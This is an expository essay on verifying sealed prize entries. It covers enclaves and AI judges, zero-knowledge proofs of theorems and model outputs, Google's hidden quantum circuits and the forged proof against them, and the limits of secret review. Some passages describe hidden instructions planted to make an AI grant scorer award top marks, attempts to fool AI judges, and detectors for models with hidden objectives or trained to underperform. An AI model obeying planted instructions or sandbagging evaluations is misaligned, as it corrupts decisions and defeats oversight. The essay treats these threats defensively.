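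A successful check had a small average effect, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much after a successful check, while GPT-4o revealed 71% less. The experiment used no real enclave, and the models had only the text they received to rely on. A prize can avoid this problem by having an ordinary program verify the attestation before releasing the entry to any agent. But an AI judge also receives the entrant's argument as text, and no ordinary program can check whether the argument is true.

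In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes that an AI model score public grant applications inside an enclave while the agency keeps the model and its scoring guide secret. The crudest way for an applicant to manipulate the model is to hide instructions in a document, such as white text telling it to award the maximum score. Before the model reads each document, software reduces it to its visible text and records anything suspicious.

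The enclave then signs a record of the evaluation, which contains hashes of the original document and the cleaned version, the measurements of the model and scoring guide, the time, and the model's report. The agency publishes the hashes of the model and scoring guide beforehand, so that it can't change its criteria after seeing the applications. An unsuccessful applicant can have an auditor check that the agency used the model and guide it had announced. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the published hashes, since the agency has an interest in the outcome.

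Removing hidden text doesn't protect the judge from a bad argument in the visible text. Research that Bicakci cites found that language models' scores for grant proposals partly agreed with human experts' scores, but also varied with a proposal's length and framing and with signs of the applicant's institution. Bicakci therefore leaves the funding decision to a human panel that reads both the application and the AI's report, whereas people judging a sealed argument would have only the report.

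An entrant with a copy of the AI judge could also test many wordings of a flawed argument in advance and submit only one that passes. If the judge wrongly accepts each wording with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that at least one of 100 wordings passes is over 99%. To prevent this, the sponsor could use a model that the entrant cannot access, or choose the judge at random from several models after the entrant has committed to the text.

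The sponsor could estimate the judge's error rate by giving it a mix of sound arguments and arguments with known flaws. This would work best for errors such as a missing step in a proof. It would be less useful for disputes like the one over the off-switch problem, where experts who had read the same paper couldn't agree on whether it had a flaw. An AI judge would have to take a side, and there is no agreed answer to check its verdict against.

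Relying on an AI judge is also somewhat circular when the entry concerns AI alignment, because the sponsor would be trusting a language model to assess a method for deciding whether language models can be trusted. An AI judge is probably better suited to assisting a human panel, for example by searching a long entry for errors that the panel can then check.

### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a particular program processed particular files and produced a particular result. Bicakci stresses that it doesn't show that the model was accurate or the scoring guide sensible. If the judges tested the detector on 40 models with crudely planted objectives, the enclave would sign a perfect score just as it would sign one from a difficult test.

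Better hardware wouldn't change this. Petrie and colleagues want their tamper-proof chips to support private evaluations of AI models, but they think designing evaluations that still work on models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem. The chips might be able to verify that a model hadn't been trained this way, but doing so without revealing private details of the training would also be hard.

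Someone therefore has to examine the test as well as the attestation. The judges could let an independent expert study the 40 models before the contest, or they could publish the models after the verdict, since the models contain no part of the detector. Publishing them would let outsiders see how difficult the test was, but future entrants could study them too, so the judges would have to train new models for the next contest.

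## Zero-knowledge proofs of a sealed result

An enclave protects a sealed entry only while nobody breaks the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the entrant keeps possession of the entry and proves mathematically to the judges that a statement about it is true, without revealing anything else about it.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Suppose an entrant tells a colour-blind judge that two otherwise identical pens are different colours. The judge holds the pens behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the entrant whether the pens changed places. They do this 20 times.

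The test is complete, meaning an honest entrant always passes, because anyone who sees the colours can answer correctly every time. It is sound, meaning a false claim almost always fails. If the pens were the same colour, the entrant could only guess, and would get all 20 answers right about once in a million attempts. The test is zero-knowledge because the judge already knows each answer and could have written out the whole exchange alone, so the judge doesn't learn which pen is red.

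A recording of the test would convince nobody else, since the judge and the entrant could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A prize needs something that many people can check. In most practical systems, the entrant first commits to the hidden data, then answers random questions about it. The entrant can derive the questions from a hash of the commitment, whose value nobody can predict, and put all the answers in one file. Cryptographers call this file a proof, but "certificate" is clearer when the hidden entry is itself a mathematical proof.

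The entrant can now retry in private until the questions happen to be easy, so odds of one in a million are no longer enough. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system that certifies the output of language models, gives an error of about one in 2^103.

A theorem prize also needs knowledge soundness, meaning that only someone who has the hidden proof can produce a certificate. Otherwise the certificate might show only that the theorem is true. Even with knowledge soundness, the entrant could have stolen the proof.

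### Circuits and virtual machines

Certifying a statement requires first turning it into a circuit, a fixed list of additions, multiplications and equalities between whole numbers modulo a large prime. The entrant then fills in the hidden numbers and proves that every equality holds.

The entrant can also add hints that reduce the computation needed for checking. For example, to show that a hidden number x is not zero, the entrant supplies another hidden number i for which i · x = 1, which is impossible if x is zero. With the prime 23 and x = 5, i would be 14, because 14 · 5 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Checking the hint takes one multiplication, while testing whether x is zero from x alone would take hundreds with a realistic prime.

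Engineers can design a circuit by hand for one kind of statement. The certificate then takes less computation to produce, but the circuit takes a long time to design and works only for that kind of statement. Alternatively, they can build one circuit for a virtual machine, a simple processor that exists only as software. The entrant can then compile any program for that processor, run it on a hidden input, and certify that the processor followed every instruction. This avoids designing a new circuit for each kind of statement, but certifying each instruction takes far more computation than running it.

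The judges identify the program by its hash, so the program is normally public and only its input is hidden. An entrant who wants to hide a program can supply it as the input to a public interpreter (a program that runs other programs), but the proof then takes more computation.

### Certifying that a theorem has a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It treats a theorem as a type, a description of some kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A", for example, is a small program that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Lean's checker confirms that the program accepts and returns the right types. For a theorem T with a hidden proof, the entrant certifies this statement:

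there is a p such that typecheck(T, p) = true.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh designed a circuit for this by hand in *zkPi* (2024). The entrant supplies every step of the checker's reasoning, and the circuit only confirms that each step follows from the others. They tested it on 2,000 existing theorems, half from Lean's standard library and half from mathlib, a much broader collection of mathematics. It succeeded on 57.9% of the standard library theorems and 14.1% of the mathlib theorems. Each certificate was 240 bytes long and took at most about four and a half minutes to produce on an eight-core machine, not counting setup.

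Most of the failures on mathlib came from running out of memory. Lean normally relies on theorems it has already checked, whereas *zkPi* proved each one from first principles. Another fifth or so of the mathlib theorems used a feature of Lean that the circuit didn't support. An alignment theorem that builds on modern mathematics would probably have run into one of these problems.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a group of MIT students, tried both routes in *microLean and macroLean*. They wrote a small checker for a simplified version of Lean, and separately ran an existing checker for the full language in a virtual machine. The table gives their results for a trivial theorem, that "not not not A" implies "not A".

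| Method | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | – | 1.2 ms | 3 KB |
| Simplified checker, zero-knowledge | 3.4 s | 930 ms | 3.1 MB |
| Full checker, not zero-knowledge | 11.9 s | 58 ms | 2.66 MB |
| Full checker, zero-knowledge | 909 s | 292 ms | 4.05 KB |

Producing the zero-knowledge certificate with the full checker took 909 seconds, about 760,000 times as long as checking the original proof. Most of that time went on a final step whose size doesn't depend on the theorem. A proof that n + m = m + n took ten times as long as the trivial theorem without zero knowledge, but only 5% longer with it. A fifteen-minute wait is negligible for a large prize. For a long enough proof, though, the earlier stage would take most of the time, and the students tested only three small theorems. They saw no obstacle except speed to using the full checker on larger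 theorems, whereas their simplified checker could not certify that the square root of 2 is irrational.

A bug in the checker could let an entrant certify a false theorem. Wang and colleagues note that a security firm exploited such bugs in 2026 to forge a certificate like one Google had published. The full-checker version also publishes a hash of its input, which contains the hidden proof. The students don't describe including a random number in that hash, so a rival could use the hash to confirm that a leaked copy of the proof is genuine.

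### Certifying what a trained model did

For a trained model, the statement being proved is that some set of weights matches a published commitment and makes the model produce output y from prompt x. The judges see the commitment, the prompt and the output, but not the weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which does this for a model with 400 billion weights. The table compares it with three other systems. The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and Solberg gives the time for Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT*.

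| System | Model | Time to produce a certificate | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s for one run | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | about 22 s for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |

The systems ran on different hardware and handled different amounts of text, so their times don't show which is fastest. For example, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds on an ordinary processor for the smallest GPT-2 and only 16 tokens. But the largest certified model grew from 13 billion to 400 billion weights in about two years. FlashProve benefited from the design of its model, which uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

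According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 GPU. This takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Each certificate is about 19 MB, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 17 seconds. Anthropic proved the protocol secure in Lean, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

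Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) also reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and hides a model's weights but not its architecture, which might be the entrant's discovery. The time taken to produce a certificate could leak information about the weights. Sable handles longer texts, but about 19,000 of its certificates together would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

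Both systems certify a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary software varies from run to run. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number version chose a different token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 7% chance of differing, only about 3% of 50-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choices at every position. A sponsor can avoid the mismatch by requiring entrants to submit the whole-number version and testing only that version.

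*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes certifying random samples of the ordinary computation. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the work and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it is too lax for an entrant who could win a billion dollars by cheating. Song also warns that if a system's failures to produce a certificate depend on hidden data, each failure reveals something about that data. An entrant could also fake such failures to avoid difficult questions, so the judges should count a missing certificate as a wrong answer.

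### What the entrant could certify about the detector

A contest that used certificates would go as follows:

1. The entrant publishes a commitment to the detector.
2. The judges send the entrant 40 new test models and a random seed, but keep the answer key.
3. The entrant runs the detector and returns 40 answers, each with a certificate that the committed program produced it from that model and that seed.
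4. The judges check the certificates and count the correct answers.

The answers must come from the program the entrant has already committed to, so nobody can secretly type them in, and the entrant can't use anything they learn by studying the test models by hand. The judges choose the seed because an entrant who chose it could try thousands and submit the luckiest run. Unlike an enclave, this method reveals the test models to the entrant, so the judges can't reuse them.

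If the detector needs 100,000 tokens from each model, as in the enclave example, the proofs would take about ten hours on one H100 at FlashProve's speed. Committing to the 40 models would take another 26 hours, at 39 minutes each. These figures assume models like Llama 4 Maverick and leave out the detector's own calculations. FlashProve would also need changes, because anyone checking its certificates must see the prompts, and the detector's questions may need to stay secret.

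Some detectors would take much less computation to certify. For example, a detector might run the model on public questions and take a secret weighted sum of the model's internal signals. The judges have the models, so they can compute the signals themselves. The entrant only has to certify whether the sum exceeds a hidden threshold, which takes thousands of multiplications instead of trillions. The certificate should reveal only yes or no, because the judges could work out the secret weights from enough exact sums.

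The entrant might also want to prove that the detector's weights came from the training data in the deposit, so that the escrow agent wouldn't have to repeat the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs of training, took 15.7 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens on a model with 125 million weights, and 130.6 seconds on one with 13 billion. At the faster rate, covering a billion tokens would take almost a year. The judges could check a random sample of the training, but this might miss a small amount of undeclared data.

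Certificates for all 40 answers would prove the detector's score on those 40 models, but the score would have the same 21-point margin of error as in any other test of that size. The entrant also couldn't certify that the judges had chosen suitable models.

### The statement has to be public, and right

To cover every model, the entrant would need a theorem such as "for every language model M, the detector outputs yes exactly when M has a hidden objective". Lean can't check this until someone defines a hidden objective mathematically.

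A sponsor could say that a model has a secret loyalty if someone trained it to have one. But a model trained that way and a model trained differently could in principle end up with exactly the same weights, and a detector that sees only the weights would be wrong about one of them. The sponsor could instead define a secret loyalty as doing something harmful in some situation, but then someone has to define harm. A narrower condition would be that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model produce any phrase on a given list. This could be expressed in Lean, but a model could have a secret loyalty without using any of those phrases.

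Even a simple specification can omit something. Laufer and colleagues took about 25 minutes to certify a hidden program that removes duplicates from a list. The public statement required that the new list contain no duplicates, keep every value from the old list, and add no others. A program that also scrambled the order would satisfy all three conditions. A customer who noticed this could add a fourth, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for an AI system that pursues the goals people intend.

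Someone therefore has to read the public statement as carefully as a panel would read an entry. A theorem that every model with property A is safe is trivially true if no model can have property A. The judges must also read the axioms, the proof's assumptions, because an entrant could prove anything from contradictory ones. A certificate would not have settled the argument over whether corrigibility was already solved, because that argument didn't depend on whether the proofs were correct.

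Some narrower alignment research has a statement that a zero-knowledge proof could certify. In ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, for example, a program already computes the scores. An entrant could commit to a secret method, wait for ARC to generate new networks, and then prove the method's score on them. The proof would cover only random networks.

### Whether the statement gives the method away

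A statement precise enough for the judges may reveal too much to everyone else. If the entrant certifies that "comparing the signals in layer 20 for two versions of a question detects hidden objectives", the statement gives away the method. The entrant could more safely certify only that some program, within a stated size and running time, gets a given score. Even these limits give rivals clues. If the detector takes one second per model, they know that it doesn't question the model at length. They also learn that a solution exists, which may persuade them to keep looking.

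With *zkPi*, the public also sees any new types of object that the proof defines and upper limits on the proof's length. The entrant can raise the limits to disguise the true length, but the certificate then takes longer to produce. Laufer and colleagues consider the exposed definitions a minor leak, because most proofs use definitions that are already public. The leak could be more serious for an alignment theorem, whose main discovery might be a new definition of what it means for a system to have a goal.

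The sponsor can avoid most of this by publishing the statement before the contest, because a sponsor who doesn't know the method can't reveal it. But the sponsor then has to know exactly what it wants to reward, which Karnofsky found difficult in 2022. If the entrant writes the statement instead, a panel could read it in confidence and publish only its hash. Outsiders would then have to trust the panel about what the entrant had proved.

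## Google's hidden quantum circuits: a sealed result in 2026

In March 2026, researchers at Google and three other institutions announced that they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break Bitcoin's cryptography with fewer resources than earlier methods. They considered the method too dangerous to publish, so they supported their announcement with a zero-knowledge proof. Outsiders had to judge the claim without seeing the work, as they would with a sealed prize entry. By early June, a security firm had forged a proof of a better result, and a French researcher had published designs that needed about the same resources as Google's.

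### What was at stake

A Bitcoin owner spends money by signing with a private key, a secret number k. The owner computes the matching public key, a point on a curve, by adding up k copies of a fixed public point under a special addition rule. An ordinary computer can do this quickly but has no practical way to work back from the public key to k. A large quantum computer could recover k with Shor's 1994 algorithm. A thief who did so could sign as the owner, and no bank can reverse the payment.

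Researchers measure the computing resources this attack needs in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's working memory, and each one takes hundreds of physical qubits because the hardware makes errors. Toffoli gates are the elementary operations that account for most of the running time. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two quantum circuits, or lists of operations to perform. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 and 70 million. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and twice as many qubits.

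At 10 microseconds per gate, plus 50% for overheads, the two circuits would take about 23 and 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before seeing the public key, which would leave about 12 or 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one before it goes through. The machine would need just under half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates. No such machine exists. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

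Google's team had published its earlier code-breaking circuits in full. This time, Babbush and colleagues argued that a detailed design could help criminals and hostile states. They still wanted to publish the computing resources the circuits needed, because cryptocurrency developers who thought the danger was remote might put off switching to quantum-resistant cryptography. But an alarming estimate without evidence could damage confidence in a currency. The proof was meant to provide that evidence without revealing the design. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google had consulted the US government, and urge other teams to do the same.

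Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, had meant to publish it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he recalls that he met objections and that the proof was a compromise. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years, but put the chance above 10%.

### What the proof checked

The proof covered only one step of the attack, the addition of two points, which Google's version of Shor's algorithm performs 28 times. The rest of the algorithm is public, so anyone can work out the total number of gates. The circuit with fewer qubits uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition, and looking up points in a table adds about 197,000. Multiplying the sum by 28 gives 81 million, within the announced 90 million.

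For this circuit, Babbush and colleagues proved that they had a circuit with a published hash that:

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in all;
- adds points correctly on 9,024 test inputs.

Google's researchers wrote a public program that simulates the hidden circuit, checks its answers against ordinary arithmetic, and counts the qubits and gates. They then ran the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. An ordinary computer can simulate this circuit, though not every quantum circuit, because this one uses only a restricted set of operations.

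The program derived the test inputs by hashing the circuit, so any change to the circuit would change all the inputs. The researchers therefore couldn't choose the inputs first and build a circuit that worked only on those.

A circuit that passes may still be wrong on inputs outside the sample. If it is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, it passes 9,024 independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^9024.

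| Inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 41% |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.2% | about 1 in 70 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 2^131 |

The odds of 1 in 8,300 offer limited protection because the test takes place in private, so someone with a faulty circuit could retry until it passed. Adding two operations that cancel each other out would leave the circuit's behavior unchanged but change its hash, and the program would then generate new test inputs. A circuit with 0.1% errors would need about 8,300 such attempts on average, which a computer could make easily. With 1% errors, no feasible number of attempts would be enough, so the researchers claimed only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. That is enough for the attack, because a thief whose first run fails can try again.

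Entrants in a later contest used this trick. Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, launched the contest, ECDSA.Fail, on 30 May using Google's public checking software, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). Long, Pender and colleagues explain in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) that entrants could vary a few operations that did nothing, and each variation produced a different set of test inputs. This gave entrants 2^48 possible sets in which to search for one their circuit would pass. One leading circuit made no errors in its 9,024 official tests but was wrong on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. Its chance of passing any one set was about 1 in 34 million. The contest accepted approximate circuits, and the paper reports the practice openly.

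Prize judges can prevent such retries by choosing the random seed for the test inputs themselves after the entrant publishes the commitment. If the circuit then passes all 9,024 tests, the judges can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.03% of inputs. For a detector that gets all 40 test models right, the corresponding limit is 7%.

The proof didn't cover Google's most alarming figures, nine minutes and half a million physical qubits, which depend on assumptions about how fast and accurate future hardware will be. A reader could easily think they were proved too, because they appeared in the same announcement.

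### The forged proof

In April, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that Google's own software accepted as valid. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the certified limits:

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
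| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Keegan Ryan, who found the bugs, produced a proof that correctly showed Google's program had run and output these figures. The figures were wrong because the program had counted wrongly, not because he had broken the cryptography.

The program represented each type of operation by a number from 0 to 17 and didn't check that the number was in range. Google's programmers had turned off some safety checks, presumably because every check adds to the computation needed to produce a proof. By choosing a number outside the range, Ryan made the program skip the instruction that counts a Toffoli gate and go straight to the one that performs it. The program therefore reported zero Toffoli gates for a circuit that used about six million.

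The program also let him use one qubit as both the inputs and the output of a Toffoli gate, which reset it to zero. A real quantum computer can't erase information with such a gate, because the operation has to be reversible. Much of the difficulty of designing these circuits is clearing intermediate results without erasing them, but Ryan could erase them. Even so, his first working version needed 1,288 qubits, and he had to adapt a space-saving method from a 2003 paper to beat both of Google's circuits.

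Google fixed the program and published new proofs for the same circuits. The bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claim. But before the fix, outsiders couldn't tell from a proof alone whether its maker had a good circuit or had exploited the bugs.

Ryan could choose which gates to hide, so a cheat using the same method could have reported a believable 1.9 million Toffoli gates instead of none, which any expert would have found suspicious. The winners of the pet-adoption contest kept their result believable in a similar way, by using only some of their stolen answers.

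A prize that paid automatically on a valid proof would have paid for this forgery. The sponsor should therefore publish the checking program well before the contest and reward anyone who forges a proof with it. A second, independently written program would make it harder for one bug to decide the result. The entrant should also have to keep the entry and prove the result again if someone finds a bug before the sponsor pays. Trail of Bits says it could find the flaws only because Google had released its simulator and clear instructions. Google did this without revealing its circuits, and a sponsor can likewise publish the checking program while the entry stays secret.

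The rules also need to specify exactly which file the entrant must hash. The published hashes of Google's circuits changed between the two versions of its paper because the researchers hashed the same circuits in a different format. The choice of proof system also matters if the entry is to stay sealed for decades. Google's relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could one day forge its proofs.

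### The rediscovery

On 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement, a researcher at the French institute Inria published circuits that need similar resources, with the code to build and test them. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. They gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs.

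The most resource-intensive part of adding two points is multiplying and dividing modulo a large prime. Earlier circuits performed division with a version of Euclid's algorithm that updates two pairs of numbers together. Schrottenloher's circuit runs the algorithm on one pair, records each choice it makes, and replays those choices on the other pair. This takes less memory, and the replay can carry out the multiplication or division directly, which saves several steps.

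He took the idea from an earlier paper by Google researchers, which used it for a different problem. Gidney confirmed that the key ideas were the same as in the hidden circuits. His team had known that its earlier work revealed the secret, and hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

Rivals could also get a clue from the published limits. In April, Trail of Bits had pointed out that a well-known older method needs an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps. A circuit based on that method could reach Google's figures only by avoiding those extra qubits, so a rival knew which problem to work on.

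More than 100 people, many of them using AI agents, then improved on the published designs in the ECDSA.Fail contest, which scored circuits by multiplying their qubit and Toffoli gate counts. By 26 July the best score had fallen from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, compared with 2.993 billion for Google's better circuit. The contest set a slightly easier task, but Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to a task like Google's and still needed fewer qubits and gates. In October, Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, reported an open circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's gate limit.

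No contest entry used the record-and-replay method until Schrottenloher had published it. This is weak evidence that the secret would have lasted longer without that publication, because the contest had begun only a few days earlier.

Schrottenloher's circuits also confirmed that Google's figures were achievable, and anyone could run them without trusting Google's checking program. But they couldn't show that Google already had such a circuit in March. That would matter for a prize, because the sponsor has to know who found the result first.

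### Whether Google should have published

Gidney concluded that "we should just publish openly". He gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail:

- **Attention:** Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought the publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. ECDSA.Fail was a direct result of Google's paper.
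- **Knowing that a solution exists:** The statistician George Dantzig once solved two open problems because he thought they were homework. Someone who knows that a solution exists doesn't waste time wondering whether to look for one.
- **Coercion:** A proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the secret.

Google's concern about misuse was reasonable, but two months of secrecy did little to address it because nobody had a computer that could run the circuits. Security teams needed reliable estimates. In an earlier article, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), Ivezic argued that they could use the estimates with confidence once open circuits had confirmed them. Google's proof had given security teams some of that confidence in March, but the forgery then weakened it.

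A short delay might matter more for an alignment result, because if the detector's method also helps developers train stronger models, they could use it the day they learn it. But all three of Gidney's reasons would apply more strongly to a billion-dollar prize. The award would attract far more attention than a technical paper, confirm that the problem has a solution, and identify someone with a secret worth a billion dollars. Before promising secrecy, the sponsor should at least ask an independent expert to read the entrant's earlier papers and judge how much they reveal.

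### How an alignment entry differs

Google's claim was unusually easy to check. Everyone agrees on what it means to add two points, and a short program can compute the right answer, generate thousands of new test inputs with almost no computation, and count the gates and qubits. Researchers also agreed on how to calculate the resources needed for the whole attack from those needed for one addition.

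ARC's contest on random neural networks has most of these advantages, but the detector has few of them. The right answer is known only for planted objectives, and a detector that scores well on those may do worse on objectives that arise by accident.

Rare errors also matter more for the detector than for Google's circuits. Shor's algorithm only needs point addition to work on most inputs, so Google could ignore the exceptions. A detector that is right about 99% of models could still be useless if the other 1% are the ones trained to evade it. Random tests would seldom include such models, so 9,024 correct answers would be little evidence that the detector works on them.

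## What is lost when outsiders cannot examine the work

Models that could defeat the detector may be so rare that random tests miss them, so someone has to search for them deliberately. Anyone could do this if the entrant published the method, but only the judges can while the entry stays sealed, so some errors may never be found. Sealing the entry also prevents researchers from building on the result, developers from using it to make their own systems safer, and the public from checking the judges' decision or the entrant's claim to the credit.

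### Errors that stay unfound

Police, ambulance crews and soldiers in more than 100 countries use TETRA, a European digital radio standard from the 1990s. The standards body, ETSI, kept its ciphers secret for decades and showed them only to companies that signed a secrecy agreement. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and published several weaknesses. One cipher, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. Trying every 80-bit key would take about 281 trillion times as long.

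ETSI denied that the weakness was a backdoor and said that export controls determined the cipher's strength. If so, some people knew about the weakness all along, and secrecy only hid it from the buyers. Midnight Blue found no comparable shortcut in TEA2, the cipher for European police forces. ETSI has since agreed to publish the ciphers.

Outsiders caught a worse flaw in SIKE before it could become a standard. SIKE was a candidate in an open contest that NIST, the US standards institute, ran to choose encryption that quantum computers can't break. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to another round. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

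Public review took a long time to find the flaw in SIKE. Cryptographers had been able to study the method behind SIKE since 2011, and the attack relied on a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. A panel of cryptographers would probably have approved SIKE in 2021, because most of them didn't know the theorem was relevant.

The detector has more in common with defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by making changes too slight for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven depended on an effect that hid the information standard attacks use to choose their changes. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. Researchers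 later re-tested published defences for language models and broke many of those too.

The inventors of these defences had tested them, and peer reviewers had approved the papers. A prize panel that relied on the standard attacks could have made the same mistake, and if the defences had been secret, nobody else could have corrected it.

### How many people read published work

Suppose that publishing the detector would bring it 200 independent readers, each with a 2% chance of seeing a serious flaw. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.98^200, or about 2%. A secret panel of five experts, each with a 30% chance of seeing the flaw, would miss it 17% of the time. The public's advantage depends on how many people read the work carefully.

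| Careful readers, at 2% each | Chance that all miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 88 | 17% |
| 200 | 2% |

Most published work has far fewer than 88 careful readers, and OpenAI's release of mathematics in 2026 shows that even famous work can have few for each paper. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an AI model that it hadn't released to the public. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others.

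Reports disagree about who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI is right, the withdrawals are not evidence that public reading is valuable.

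The catalogue still listed 719 manuscripts on 29 October (Bañuelos, *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, 2026), and a month later Infobae reported only three withdrawals. The low number may mean that most of the proofs are sound, or that few people have read them. Software has checked the main result in only about 42% of cases, using the proof language Lean. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean check. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the texts, he would probably have deleted them.

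If 1,000 mathematicians each read three manuscripts carefully, each manuscript would have about four readers. If each reader had a 2% chance of catching a given flaw, all four would miss it 92% of the time. Four specialists with a 30% chance each would all miss it 24% of the time, but someone would have to persuade them to spend weeks on a machine-written proof.

In mid-October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, joined OpenAI and Anthropic in committing $15 million to help mathematicians evaluate such work. That is about $21,000 per manuscript, though the fund has other purposes, such as teaching researchers to use AI tools. Not all of the total is money; Anthropic's $5 million, for example, includes computing time and access to its models, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI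 Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation will choose recipients from proposals.

The sponsor of a billion-dollar prize could pay for many more judges. Eleven judges, each with a 30% chance of finding a flaw, would all miss it only 2% of the time, the same rate as the 200 public readers. But if each judge had a 5% chance of leaking the entry, the chance of at least one leak would be 43%.

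Public readers are still less likely than a panel to all overlook the same kinds of flaw. If all 200 readers could recognise only the same half of all possible flaws, they would miss a flaw about half the time. If 50 of them came from other fields and could recognise flaws in both halves, the group would miss one 19% of the time. The attack on SIKE used a theorem that cryptographers don't usually learn, and a sponsor choosing eleven judges might not have thought to invite someone who knew it.

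It is hard to say how much more often sealed work is wrong, because the known cases are a biased sample. TETRA became famous because outsiders broke it. Secret designs that hold up rarely get attention, and outsiders usually can't confirm that they held up. The full Skipjack cipher is an exception, because the government declassified it. The flaws in published papers that no one has read carefully also go uncounted.

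### Judges nobody can hold to account

OpenAI soon put a panel in the position of judging a sealed prize entry. On 26 October 2026 it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The equations predict experimental results very well, but mathematicians want proof that they define a consistent theory. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, requires this proof and a second result about particle masses, known as the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part.

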